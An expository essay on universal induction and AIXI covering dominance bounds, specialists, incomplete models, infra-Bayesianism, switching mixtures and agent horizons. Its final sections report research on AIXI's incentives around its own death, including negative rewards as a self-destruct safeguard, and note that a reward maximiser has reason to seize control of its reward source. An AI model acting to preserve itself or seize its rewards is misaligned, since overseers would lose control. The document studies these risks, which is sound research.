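$$\mathbb{E}\,\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $C$ depends only on the predictor and the coding conventions. The source itself may be uncomputable. Apart from $C$, this is the bound that the ordinary mixture satisfies for a complete computable source. Kusum extends the theorem to events that concern the next $m$ bits, at the price of a bound about $m$ times as large.

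If the two limits are equal on some bits, the model gives exact probabilities for those bits and none for the rest. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether their theorem extends to rules of this kind. Kusum's theorem shows that it does for the predictor with a reflective oracle, but does not settle the question for the ordinary $M$.

Comparison hypotheses also give a form of *calibration*. If the predictor keeps giving a 1 a probability between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s on those occasions eventually gets arbitrarily close to that range (strictly, the average gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range). This holds on every sequence, whether or not any model fits it. If the predictor's forecasts in that range were persistently too low, a hypothesis that copied its forecasts but raised them slightly there would outperform it by an unlimited margin, which dominance rules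 out.

Kusum also asks whether every hypothesis in the class can be described as an amendment of the predictor, and the answer is yes for a suitably chosen predictor. The construction stores the hypotheses' probabilities in the predictor's forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. A sequence can begin with at most one of these strings, so the change lowers its probability by at most a factor of three.

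### Specialists that may abstain

Another approach is to accept partial hypotheses as they are and change how we average them. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies predictors called *specialists*, which are "awake" when they make a prediction and "asleep" when they abstain. The motivating application is sorting news articles into categories, using about 100,000 words as clues. Each word can have its own specialist, which is awake only for articles that contain that word.

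The SBayes algorithm predicts with the weighted average of the predictions of the specialists that are awake. It then updates their weights by Bayes' rule, rescaled so that the total weight of the awake specialists stays the same. The weights of the sleeping specialists don't change. For repeated bits, two specialists are enough. The copier is awake only on even bits and gives probability 1 to a repeat of the previous bit. The fair coin is always awake and gives probability 1/2 to each possible bit. Each specialist starts with weight 1/2.

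| Even bit | Copier's weight beforehand | Probability of a repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2nd | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3rd | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 4th | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Only the fair coin is awake on the odd bits, so no weights change there, whatever the bits are. The total log loss on the even bits approaches one bit and never exceeds it. In general, the algorithm's total loss over the rounds when a given specialist is awake exceeds that specialist's loss on those rounds by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the specialist's starting weight. Freund and colleagues make no assumption about where the data come from.

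SBayes and Kusum's construction are the same idea. Suppose we treat every sleeping specialist as if it had repeated the mixture's forecast. It then predicts that bit exactly as well as the mixture, so ordinary Bayesian updating leaves its weight unchanged, as SBayes does. This makes the mixture's forecast depend on itself, and the solution to the resulting equation is the average forecast of the specialists that are awake.

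No oracle is needed if the list of specialists is finite. A universal version would need a list of all computable specialists, which no program can produce, just as no program can list all and only the computable measures.

### Incomplete models as sets of measures

Specialists can leave whole bits unpredicted, but *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows a model to leave any feature of the data unpredicted. It defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability measures, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The repeated-bits model, for example, is the set of all measures under which each even-numbered bit equals the bit before it with probability 1. This set is convex because any mixture of such measures also obeys the rule.

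Kosoy points out that this model is equivalent to a specialist when the task is only to predict the next bit. Other incomplete models are not equivalent to specialists. For example, if each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model can predict that the next one is odd without predicting whether it is 1 or 3. If each observation is 0, 1 or 2, a model can put a lower bound of 0.1 on the probability of each value. This last model fits any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

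Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability 1, every model on the list that contains the true source. Because the forecasts can approach several models at once, incomplete models, unlike complete hypotheses, don't compete for a single total of belief. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the source within a model and adapts it to the forecasts.

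The forecaster works like the price in a betting market. When the forecasts conflict with a model, that model's gamblers bet against them, choosing bets that are profitable if the model is true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees a price at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so no single gambler can make an unlimited profit. The forecasts therefore can't stay away from a true model forever, because that model's gamblers would then make an unlimited profit.

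Kosoy's theorem covers a much wider range of models than Kusum's, but it gives no rate of convergence. Its convergence is also weaker than what Bayesian predictors achieve for complete hypotheses. A Bayesian who has learned the true source can trust forecasts arbitrarily far into the future, while Kosoy's forecaster is reliable only over a horizon fixed in advance.

### Infra-Bayesianism and the worst case

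To act, an agent must turn a set of measures into a decision. Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor developed *infra-Bayesianism* for this purpose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where we can't assume that the environment is among the hypotheses. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor argues that this is the normal case for a real-world agent, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other, more complex agents. Such an agent may still learn simple properties of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0".

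The decision rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the possibilities in the set. Diffractor calls the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case Murphy. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the rule with a bet. A skilled predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with a 1/2 probability of "yes". The other player can either refuse to bet or answer, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong.

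Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that the truth does not depend on his answers, and values each bet at $0.5\times1.10-0.5\times1$, a gain of 5 cents. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, so with probability 3/4 Omega can pick one that he gets wrong. His actual expected result is $0.25\times1.10-0.75\times1$, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. For any answers she gives, her set of measures contains one under which she expects to lose, so she refuses to bet.

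The example counts against Bob's particular assumptions more than against Bayesian learning. If the bets were repeated, a Bayesian agent that gave some weight to the hypothesis that its answers lose three times in four would soon learn to refuse them. Gelb replies that such proposals require Bob to believe in an odd causal structure, in which his answer affects whether he is right, whereas Ingrid needs no theory of Omega.

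The worst-case rule also makes learning from observations harder. Diffractor gives an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails", and does not know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best, so only the answer after heads is in doubt:

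| Answer after heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Each answer is then worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. The agent can fix this by remembering the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back restores the table. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore leaves its measures unnormalised after an update and attaches to each one a number for the reward expected in branches that didn't happen.

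A common objection is that most environments are not adversarial. If Omega chose the questions by tossing a coin, every bet would be worth 5 cents, and Ingrid would still refuse them all. Diffractor answers that the worst case is only a guaranteed minimum, and an agent without an adversary will do better. This is true of a given policy, but the worst-case rule also affects which policy the agent chooses, and here Ingrid chooses one that earns nothing.

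The rule can also make the value of a bet depend on which other bets are on offer. Suppose an agent's model makes no prediction about the next bit. One ticket pays $1 if the bit is 1, another pays $1 if it is 0, and each costs 10 cents. Either ticket alone loses 10 cents in the worst case, so the agent turns it down. Buying both guarantees a profit of 80 cents. An agent that plans for both offers in advance will buy both, but one that considers each as if it were the only offer will buy neither. A Bayesian would always buy at least one, because at least one outcome must have a probability of 1/2 or more.

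One way to reduce what the agent loses through caution is to give it narrower sets as well, such as "Omega chooses at random", and let it learn which of them fit. Infra-Bayesianism allows this by putting a prior over the sets and updating it with a counterpart of Bayes' theorem. The choice of starting weights for the sets is still as open as the choice of weights for complete hypotheses.

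## Combining hypotheses: joint laws and switching

A mixture averages the predictions of rival hypotheses, but hypotheses can also be combined by joining them or switching between them. A forecaster with two models of tomorrow's rainfall can average their probabilities. If one model covers rain and the other covers tides, there is nothing to average, so the forecaster joins them by accepting both and multiplying their probabilities. This gives the chance of, say, a dry day with a high tide, assuming that rain and tides don't affect each other. If one rain model does better in winter and the other in summer, the forecaster can switch between them.

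Solomonoff's mixture combines hypotheses only by averaging their predictions. But a single program can join two laws or switch between them, so the hypotheses it averages include joint laws and switching laws. The more bits such a program needs, the less weight it gets.

### The length of a joint law

Two different complete hypotheses about the same sequence can't both be true, so joining only makes sense for laws about different parts of the data. Suppose that each observation consists of a rainfall figure and a tide level. Law $A$ gives probabilities for the rainfall and law $B$ for the tides, and the joint law multiplies them. If $K(A,B)$ is the length of the shortest program for the pair, then

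$$K(A,B) \;\le\; K(A)+K(B)+c.$$

We can prove this by writing the shortest program for $A$ followed by the shortest program for $B$. No program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where the first one ends. The constant $c$ is the length of an instruction to read two programs and apply each to its own part of the data.

A joint program for two laws can be much shorter than the two separate programs combined if the laws share structure. Suppose that a law for falling apples and a law for the Moon's orbit take 300 bits each, and that 250 of those bits describe gravity in both cases. A joint program describes gravity only once, so it takes about 350 bits instead of 600. Its weight is then about $2^{250}$ times the product of the two separate weights. A unified theory therefore has a much larger prior weight than two unrelated laws that fit the data equally well.

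### Forty laws or a million hypotheses

Suppose the world has ten parts, with four candidate laws for each. A complete hypothesis picks one law for every part, so the 40 component laws combine into $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, complete hypotheses. A flat list stores a weight for each complete hypothesis, and a single observation of the third part changes every weight. If the list is factored, it stores a weight for each component law instead, and the same observation changes only four of the 40. Adding an eleventh part would quadruple the flat list but add only four weights to the factored one.

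The two lists can make exactly the same predictions, because

$$\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_{10}}\;\prod_{i=1}^{10} w_i(h_i)\,P_{h_i}(x_i) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{10}\;\sum_{h} w_i(h)\,P_{h}(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the data about part $i$ and $w_i(h)$ is the starting weight of law $h$ for that part. The left side adds up a million products, and the right side multiplies ten sums of four terms. If all the weights start out equal, the flat list gives the best combination a weight of $2^{-20}$, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that combination does. The factored list loses at most 2 bits in each of ten parts, which is the same total. The flat list therefore costs computation and memory but no accuracy.

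This works only if the starting weight of every combination is the product of the weights of its laws, and the probability of the data is a product of terms that each depend on one part's law. Weights of $2^{-K}$ generally break the first condition, because they favour laws with shared structure. We often want this. For example, if the joint law of gravity has a large weight, watching apples fall should change what we expect of the Moon.

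Evidence that bears on several parts at once breaks the second condition. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Either Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong or an unknown eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an astronomer treated the two hypotheses as independent and gave Newton's law a weight of 0.9 and an eighth planet a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that the deviation was impossible if Newton was right and there were only seven planets, and equally probable in the other three cases.

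| Combination | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Newton right, seven planets | 0.72 | 0 |
| Newton right, eight planets | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Newton wrong, seven planets | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Newton wrong, eight planets | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Newton's law now has a weight of 0.64 and "seven planets" has 0.29. Someone who stored only these separate weights and multiplied them would give 0.18 to the combination that the evidence had just ruled out. When astronomers found Neptune in 1846, the two rows with seven planets dropped to zero, which returned Newton's law to 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. With separate weights, it would have stayed at 0.64.

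A common compromise is to store tables for small groups of parts. If the ten parts form a chain and each observation involves at most two neighbouring parts, nine tables of 16 numbers are enough, or 144 numbers in all. Such tables are the basis of *Bayesian networks*. Observations that link distant parts make the tables grow, and in the worst case one table must cover all ten parts, which makes it as large as the flat list.

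### Switching at an unknown time

Suppose the data are 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, and there are two predictors. $P_0$ always gives 0 a probability of 0.9, and $P_1$ always gives 1 a probability of 0.9. Each loses 0.152 bits on each bit to which it gave probability 0.9, and 3.32 bits on each of the others. Over the whole sequence, each loses about 76 + 1,661 = 1,737 bits, so neither is better.

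An equal mixture of the two also loses 1,737 bits, whereas assigning probability 1/2 to every bit would lose only 1,000. By the end of the zeros, $P_0$ outweighs $P_1$ by a factor of $9^{500}$. Each 1 divides this factor by nine, so the weights aren't equal again until the last bit, and for nearly all of the second half the mixture predicts almost exactly as $P_0$ does.

Using $P_0$ for the first half and $P_1$ for the second would lose only 152 bits, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance when to switch. There are 1,000 possible switching times, counting "never", and two possible starting predictors. A mixture that weights these 2,000 hypotheses equally loses about 163 bits in total, because not knowing the time adds about 10 bits and not knowing the starting predictor adds 1.

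That mixture allows only one switch. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *fixed-share* method, published in 1998, allows any number. It keeps one weight for each predictor and does two things after every bit:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as an ordinary mixture does.
2. It takes a fixed fraction $\alpha$, the switching rate, from each predictor's weight and shares it equally among the others.

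The second step keeps any predictor's weight from becoming negligible. With $\alpha=0.001$, $P_1$ still has a weight of about 0.001 after 500 zeros. Four ones then raise it to about 0.89, whereas in the ordinary mixture the two predictors' weights become equal only after 500 ones.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, explain the method as a Bayesian mixture over *sequences* of predictors. In this example there are $2^{1000}$ ways to choose a predictor for each bit, and fixed share averages over all of them while storing two numbers. The prior weight of a sequence is the probability of producing it by picking the first predictor at random and then, before each later bit, switching with probability $\alpha$. For $k$ predictors, $T$ bits and $m$ blocks (so $m-1$ switches), the weight is

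$$\frac1k\left(\frac{\alpha}{k-1}\right)^{m-1}(1-\alpha)^{T-m}.$$

By dominance, minus the logarithm of this weight limits the extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the blocks in advance. Here that gives:

| Switching rate $\alpha$ | Extra loss, at most | Total loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 bits | 308 bits |
| 0.01 | 22 bits | 174 bits |
| 0.001 | 12 bits | 164 bits |
| 0.00001 | 18 bits | 170 bits |

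All of these are far below 1,737, but the user has to choose the rate beforehand. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the extra loss also keeps growing after the last switch. If the ones continued for another million bits, fixed share with $\alpha=0.001$ would lose about 1,400 bits more than $P_1$, because it would keep reserving probability for another switch. The original method also needs a finite list of predictors, but *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends it to infinite lists.

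### The switch distribution and the catch-up problem

The *switch distribution* in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) avoids both drawbacks. Each of its hypotheses is a finite list of predictors and the times at which they take over. The prior weight of a hypothesis is a product of one factor for the number of predictors, one for each predictor, and one for each switching time. The paper suggests, for example, a factor of $1/(t(t+1))$ for a first switch after $t$ bits.

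If each additional block halves the prior weight, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are equally likely in each block, a single switch after 500 bits adds at most 22 bits to the loss: 2 for the number of blocks, 2 for the predictors and 18 for the time. The total loss is at most 174 bits, and the 22-bit bound does not grow however long the ones continue. Half of the prior weight is on hypotheses that never switch, so the switch distribution's loss is at most one bit more than that of an ordinary mixture with the same weights on the predictors.

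Switching can help even when the source never changes. Van Erven and colleagues used two models to predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first predicts each character from the one before it, and the second from the two before it. Both learn their probabilities as they go, and the second has many more to learn. The first model predicted better for about 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second predicted better after that, but did not make up the lead until about character 310,000.

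An ordinary mixture of the two followed the first model for all of those 210,000 characters, although the second was predicting better. The switch distribution moved to the second model almost as soon as it became the better one. With the prior just described, a switch after 100,000 characters takes about 37 bits in all to encode and saves about 40,000. The paper calls this the *catch-up phenomenon*. It stresses that both models are crude, but argues that the same pattern is widespread because a richer model usually needs more data before it predicts better than a simpler one.

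They also study estimating a smooth probability density with histograms, where the best number of bars keeps growing with the data. They prove that the switch distribution's total expected extra loss after $n$ observations grows no faster than $n^{1/3}$, the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. They believe that ordinary averaging's loss is larger by a factor of about $(\log n)^{2/3}$, but they support this with experiments and a related theorem rather than a proof.

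### Switching inside Solomonoff's mixture

The ordinary mixture of $P_0$ and $P_1$ failed because no member of its class switches. Solomonoff's class includes "use $P_0$ for 500 bits, then $P_1$" as a single complete hypothesis, with a complexity of at most

$$K(P_0)+K(P_1)+K(500)+c.$$

By the bound that Sterkenburg states for every sequence, this complexity limits the mixture's extra loss. Compared with using $P_0$ throughout, the switching hypothesis costs only the bits for $P_1$, the time and the instruction to switch, and it saves 1,585 bits on the data. (On this particular sequence the full mixture would do better still, because "500 zeros, then ones forever" also has a short program.)

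The class contains its own mixtures, so it also contains fixed share and the switch distribution, provided that their predictors and settings are computable. The universal mixture therefore does at most a constant worse than either method.

The universal mixture can do much better than fixed share if the switches follow a pattern. Suppose the data alternate between runs of 500 zeros and 500 ones, switching 1,000 times. Fixed share doesn't learn the pattern, so even at its best rate each switch adds about 10 bits to its loss, or 10,000 bits in total. A program that switches every 500 bits has to encode the number 500 only once. If the switching times are truly random, no program can describe them all briefly, so each switch adds to the universal mixture's loss too.

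The same comparison shows how quickly the universal mixture's predictions shift away from a theory that has stopped working. They shift to a newly successful rival once the new evidence outweighs the extra length of a program that switches from the old theory to the rival. This can happen even if the rival on its own is still thousands of bits behind.

### Do people reason with complete rival theories?

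In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that Bayesian reasoning describes a special case in which we have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one of them is exactly true, and the rest are equally false. Scientific theories rarely fit this case. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be fully true, but Ngo thinks calling it false would be absurd. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth than general relativity but much closer than Aristotle's. Ngo would rather judge whole models by how near they are to the truth and what they are useful for. For instance, treating the Earth as a sphere is good for astronomy but useless for finding somewhere to ski.

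Solomonoff's theory already assesses whole models rather than single statements, as Ngo says we should, because its hypotheses are programs that predict everything observed. It also doesn't require any of these programs to be exactly true. A comment on Ngo's essay makes this point about universal mixtures, whose members are the widest class we can compute. Another comment suggests measuring how true a model is by how much noise we must add to it to get the best predictions. "The shop is 500 metres away" would become a spread of probabilities centred on 500 metres. With noise added, Newton's mechanics can score highly without being exactly right.

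The weights heavily penalise small differences in predictive accuracy, though. If one theory loses 0.01 bits more per observation than another, then after 10,000 observations its weight has fallen by a factor of $2^{100}$ relative to its rival's. Its influence on the mixture is then almost as negligible as that of a badly wrong theory, such as Aristotle's physics. Engineers keep using Newton's mechanics because it is accurate enough and much easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff's theory doesn't take ease of calculation into account.

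Theories are harder to combine when they overlap. An engineer may use one theory for how a bridge bends and another for how air flows around it, but in a strong wind the bending and the flow affect each other. Writing one program after the other won't produce a joint law, because the rule for multiplying probabilities assumes that each law has its own part of the data. Someone has to work out the interaction, and the code for it makes the combined program longer. People often rely on two such theories for years before anyone can say how they fit together, and until then they have no complete hypothesis to weight.

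Ngo also says that most scientific work consists of building models. If every physicist with a doctorate in the field had supplied one bit of usable evidence about quantum gravity, the problem would have been solved many times over. Solomonoff induction avoids having to build models by running all the computable ones. Ngo thinks this is so unlike anything a realistic agent could do that we should consider it "a different thing altogether" rather than idealised thinking.

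The usual reply is that an ideal need not describe a procedure anyone follows. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* separates research on how to build an ideal agent in principle from research on the agents we encounter. *Modeling versus Implementation* likewise treats AIXI as an abstract model rather than a design, and uses it to draw conclusions about the safety of agents much smarter than any that exist.

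If we judge only by the quality of predictions, this reply is largely right, because the universal mixture's guarantee covers every computable method, including a scientist's untidy way of combining partial theories. But a program for everything a working scientist does would be enormous, and the guarantee means little until the program has shortened the description of the data by more than its own length.

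The reply is weaker if the ideal is meant to guide people who can't carry it out. The obvious way to imitate Solomonoff induction is to list a few complete theories and update their weights by Bayes' rule. With $P_0$ and $P_1$ on the list, that method lost 1,737 bits, while tossing a coin would have lost 1,000. The remedy was still a Bayesian mixture, but over sequences of predictors instead of single predictors. Koolen and de Rooij treat its prior weights only as a way to limit the loss on whatever data arrive, not as beliefs about the world.

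## AIXI: hypotheses about how the world responds to actions

The predictors described so far could not affect their own data, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. An agent can affect what it observes, as when a robot sees one thing if it turns left and another if it turns right. A hypothesis for an agent must therefore give probabilities for what would follow each action the agent could take, including those it never takes.

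### Histories, environments and policies

At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, made up of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. A *history* is the list of actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that specifies an action after every possible history. AIXI's goal is to get as much total reward as it can. A chess-playing agent, for example, might get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 at every other step.

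*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. Each writes on a tape that the other reads, and each also has a private tape. Hutter has in mind actions and percepts as rich as video images and a lifetime of around four billion steps, so the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice. The policy therefore depends on the whole history, whereas many practical methods need a manageable number of recurring situations.

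An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_1\dots e_t \,\|\, a_1\dots a_t)$ that the percepts will be $e_1\dots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1\dots a_t$. The double bar separates what the hypothesis predicts from what it takes as given. For every action $a_t$, an environment must satisfy

$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_1\dots e_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t)\;\le\;\nu(e_1\dots e_{t-1}\,\|\,a_1\dots a_{t-1}).$$

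This adds one requirement to the semimeasure condition. Since $a_t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the agent's latest action can't change the probability of percepts it has already received.

### Building the formula

The innermost part of AIXI is a universal mixture, this time over all lower semicomputable environments:

$$\xi(e_1\dots e_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\dots e_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t).$$

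As with Solomonoff's predictor, we could instead sum $2^{-\text{length}}$ over programs, which here read the actions and print the percepts. Hutter showed in his original 2000 paper that the two sums agree up to a constant factor.

Now suppose that the agent has one step left after a history $h$. The expected reward of an action $a$ is the sum of $r\,\xi(e\mid ha)$ over all percepts $e$, where $r$ is the reward in $e$ and $\xi(e\mid ha)$ is the mixture's probability for $e$ after that history and action. The agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. With more steps left, a percept is worth its own reward plus the most that the agent can expect to collect afterwards. If $V_k(h)$ is the value of having $k$ steps left after $h$, then

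$$V_k(h)=\max_a\sum_e\big[\,r+V_{k-1}(hae)\,\big]\;\xi(e\mid ha),\qquad V_0=0.$$

AIXI is the agent that always takes an action achieving this maximum, with $k$ equal to the number of steps remaining in its lifetime $m$, its *horizon*. Written out for two steps, the first action maximises

$$\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\,(r_1+r_2)\;\xi(e_1e_2\,\|\,a_1a_2).$$

The maximum over $a_2$ comes after the sum over $e_1$ because the agent sees the first percept before it chooses the second action. Maximising over both actions at once would fix them in advance, so the agent could not use the first percept to choose the second action.

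Programs that play games of chance alternate between maximums and averages in the same way. The tree of possibilities grows quickly. With only two actions and two percepts, ten steps give $4^{10}$ histories, or about a million. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes the agent without a tree, as one that follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture.

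### Why an action is not evidence

After a history, the weight of an environment is

$$w_\nu\;\frac{\nu(e_1\dots e_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t)}{\xi(e_1\dots e_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t)},$$

where $w_\nu$ is its starting weight. The probabilities in this fraction are all probabilities of percepts. As Leike and Hutter point out, an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, so it contains no figure for how likely the agent was to act as it did. Choosing an action therefore leaves every weight where it was. The weights move only when the next percept arrives.

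*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example that shows the difference this makes. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which would be pleasant to stroke. The agent thinks it has an even chance of being infected, and that infected agents stroke kittens 90% of the time and others 30% of the time. If its hypotheses included these figures, a decision to stroke the kitten would raise the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.75, which might be reason enough to leave the kitten alone, even though doing so wouldn't cure an infection. In AIXI, the agent strokes the kitten because the decision leaves the probability at 0.5.

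The arrangement makes sense if the agent is outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't suppose the game is simulating the player. Some variants of AIXI also predict their own actions, so for them an action can be evidence about the world.

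### When is it worth trying something new?

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. In both, action L always gives a reward of 0.5. In A, which has weight 0.8, action R always gives a reward of 0. In B, which has weight 0.2, R always gives a reward of 1.

If the agent always chooses L, it collects $0.5m$ over $m$ steps. If it starts with R, the first reward shows which environment it is in. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, and the agent keeps choosing R and collects $m$ in total. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, and the agent goes back to L for the other $m-1$ steps. The expected total is

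$$0.2\,m+0.8\times0.5\,(m-1)=0.6\,m-0.4.$$

| Steps in total | Always L | R first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

So the agent stays with L if it has three steps, is indifferent at four, and tries R at five. The formula has no separate reward for curiosity. Trying R loses 0.3 in expected reward on the first step, so the agent does it only if enough steps remain to gain more than that from what it learns. If it's going to try R at all, it should do so immediately, since choosing L once and then R is worth only $0.6m-0.5$.

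The agent needs both the averaging and the planning to try R. An agent that picked the more likely environment, A, and planned only for that one would never try R, however long its lifetime. An agent that used the mixture but looked only one step ahead would not try R either, because R's expected reward on the first step is 0.2.

The example also shows that good prediction is not enough for an agent. Hutter proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities much as in Solomonoff induction, but only for the actions that the agent actually takes. An agent that keeps choosing L predicts every reward perfectly and never finds out what R does. (AIXI with its full mixture can also stop exploring for good, which counts against calling it optimal.)

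### Choosing the horizon

The decision in the example depends on $m$, so someone has to choose $m$. Hutter calls this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model, but the choice of reference machine later turned out to matter a great deal too.

A fixed lifetime is the simplest choice, but we rarely know in advance how long we'll want to run a machine. We could instead have the agent always look the same number of steps ahead. In the example, an agent that always looks three steps ahead would never try R, even if it ran for a million steps and lost about 100,000 in expected reward as a result. Everitt and colleagues add that a moving horizon can make an agent change its mind. It plans one action for the next step, but when that step comes, the horizon has moved and a different action looks better.

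Another option is to discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. In the example, R is then worth trying if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. This matches the earlier result, because the discounts $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots$ add up to 4 when $\gamma=0.75$, and the agent was indifferent at four steps. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore still means choosing an arbitrary timescale. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived. He prefers to discount step $k$ by $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes the agent look further ahead than any computable horizon would.

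Letting the horizon go to infinity can be disastrous. Suppose that $s$ days of unbroken work earn $s^2$ days of holiday, and that each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and work gives none. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and take 100 off, and one that lives for 10,100 days should work for 100 and take 10,000 off. An agent that lives for ever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. Hutter says he isn't sure whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem for any agent that plans.

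### When the percepts stop

Some environments in AIXI's mixture may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. In prediction, we can easily ignore the missing probability by rescaling the rest, but an agent has to assign it a value.

The earliest versions of AIXI got this wrong because they weighted the total reward by the probability of a complete percept sequence of length $m$, so a history that ended early contributed nothing to an action's value. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter consider an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop. The old formula assigns a higher value to an alternative that gives almost no reward but lets the percepts continue, because it evaluates actions as if the agent were certain to survive. The step-by-step formula for $V_k$ above avoids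 this flaw because it counts each reward as the agent receives it.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose interpreting the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent needs a percept before it can choose another action, so if none comes, it never acts again. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can't leave and in which its reward is always 0.

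Because dying is always worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent chooses to live. Suppose that staying alive gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ten steps, and that another action kills the agent immediately. Surviving is worth 5, so the agent chooses to live. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, surviving is worth −5 and the agent chooses to die. In an environment that never ends, subtracting a constant lowers the value of every policy equally, so the agent's choice stays the same. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

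An agent that doesn't know its environment also gets one-sided evidence about its risk of death. Its survival is evidence of safety, but it can't observe its own death, the one event that would be evidence of danger. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two environments that are the same except that one is safe and the other is fatal with probability 0.1 at each step. After the agent has survived 20 steps, the ratio of the dangerous environment's weight to the safe one's is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so the dangerous environment's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.11. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

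This applies only to actions the agent takes. If AIXI never jumps off a cliff, the hypotheses "jumping is fatal" and "jumping is harmless" predict the same percepts and keep their relative weights. The agent becomes confident that it will survive on its usual path, but may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

### Death or ignorance

In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter work out how an agent could choose actions if the missing probability means ignorance instead of death. They also replace the sum of rewards with a *utility function* that assigns a number to every possible history. One of their motives is safety, since an agent that maximises rewards has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies them. A theory of agents with other goals, such as seeking new knowledge, would therefore be useful.

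Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. If pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ has utility $1-1/t$ and never pressing it has utility 0, the agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference.

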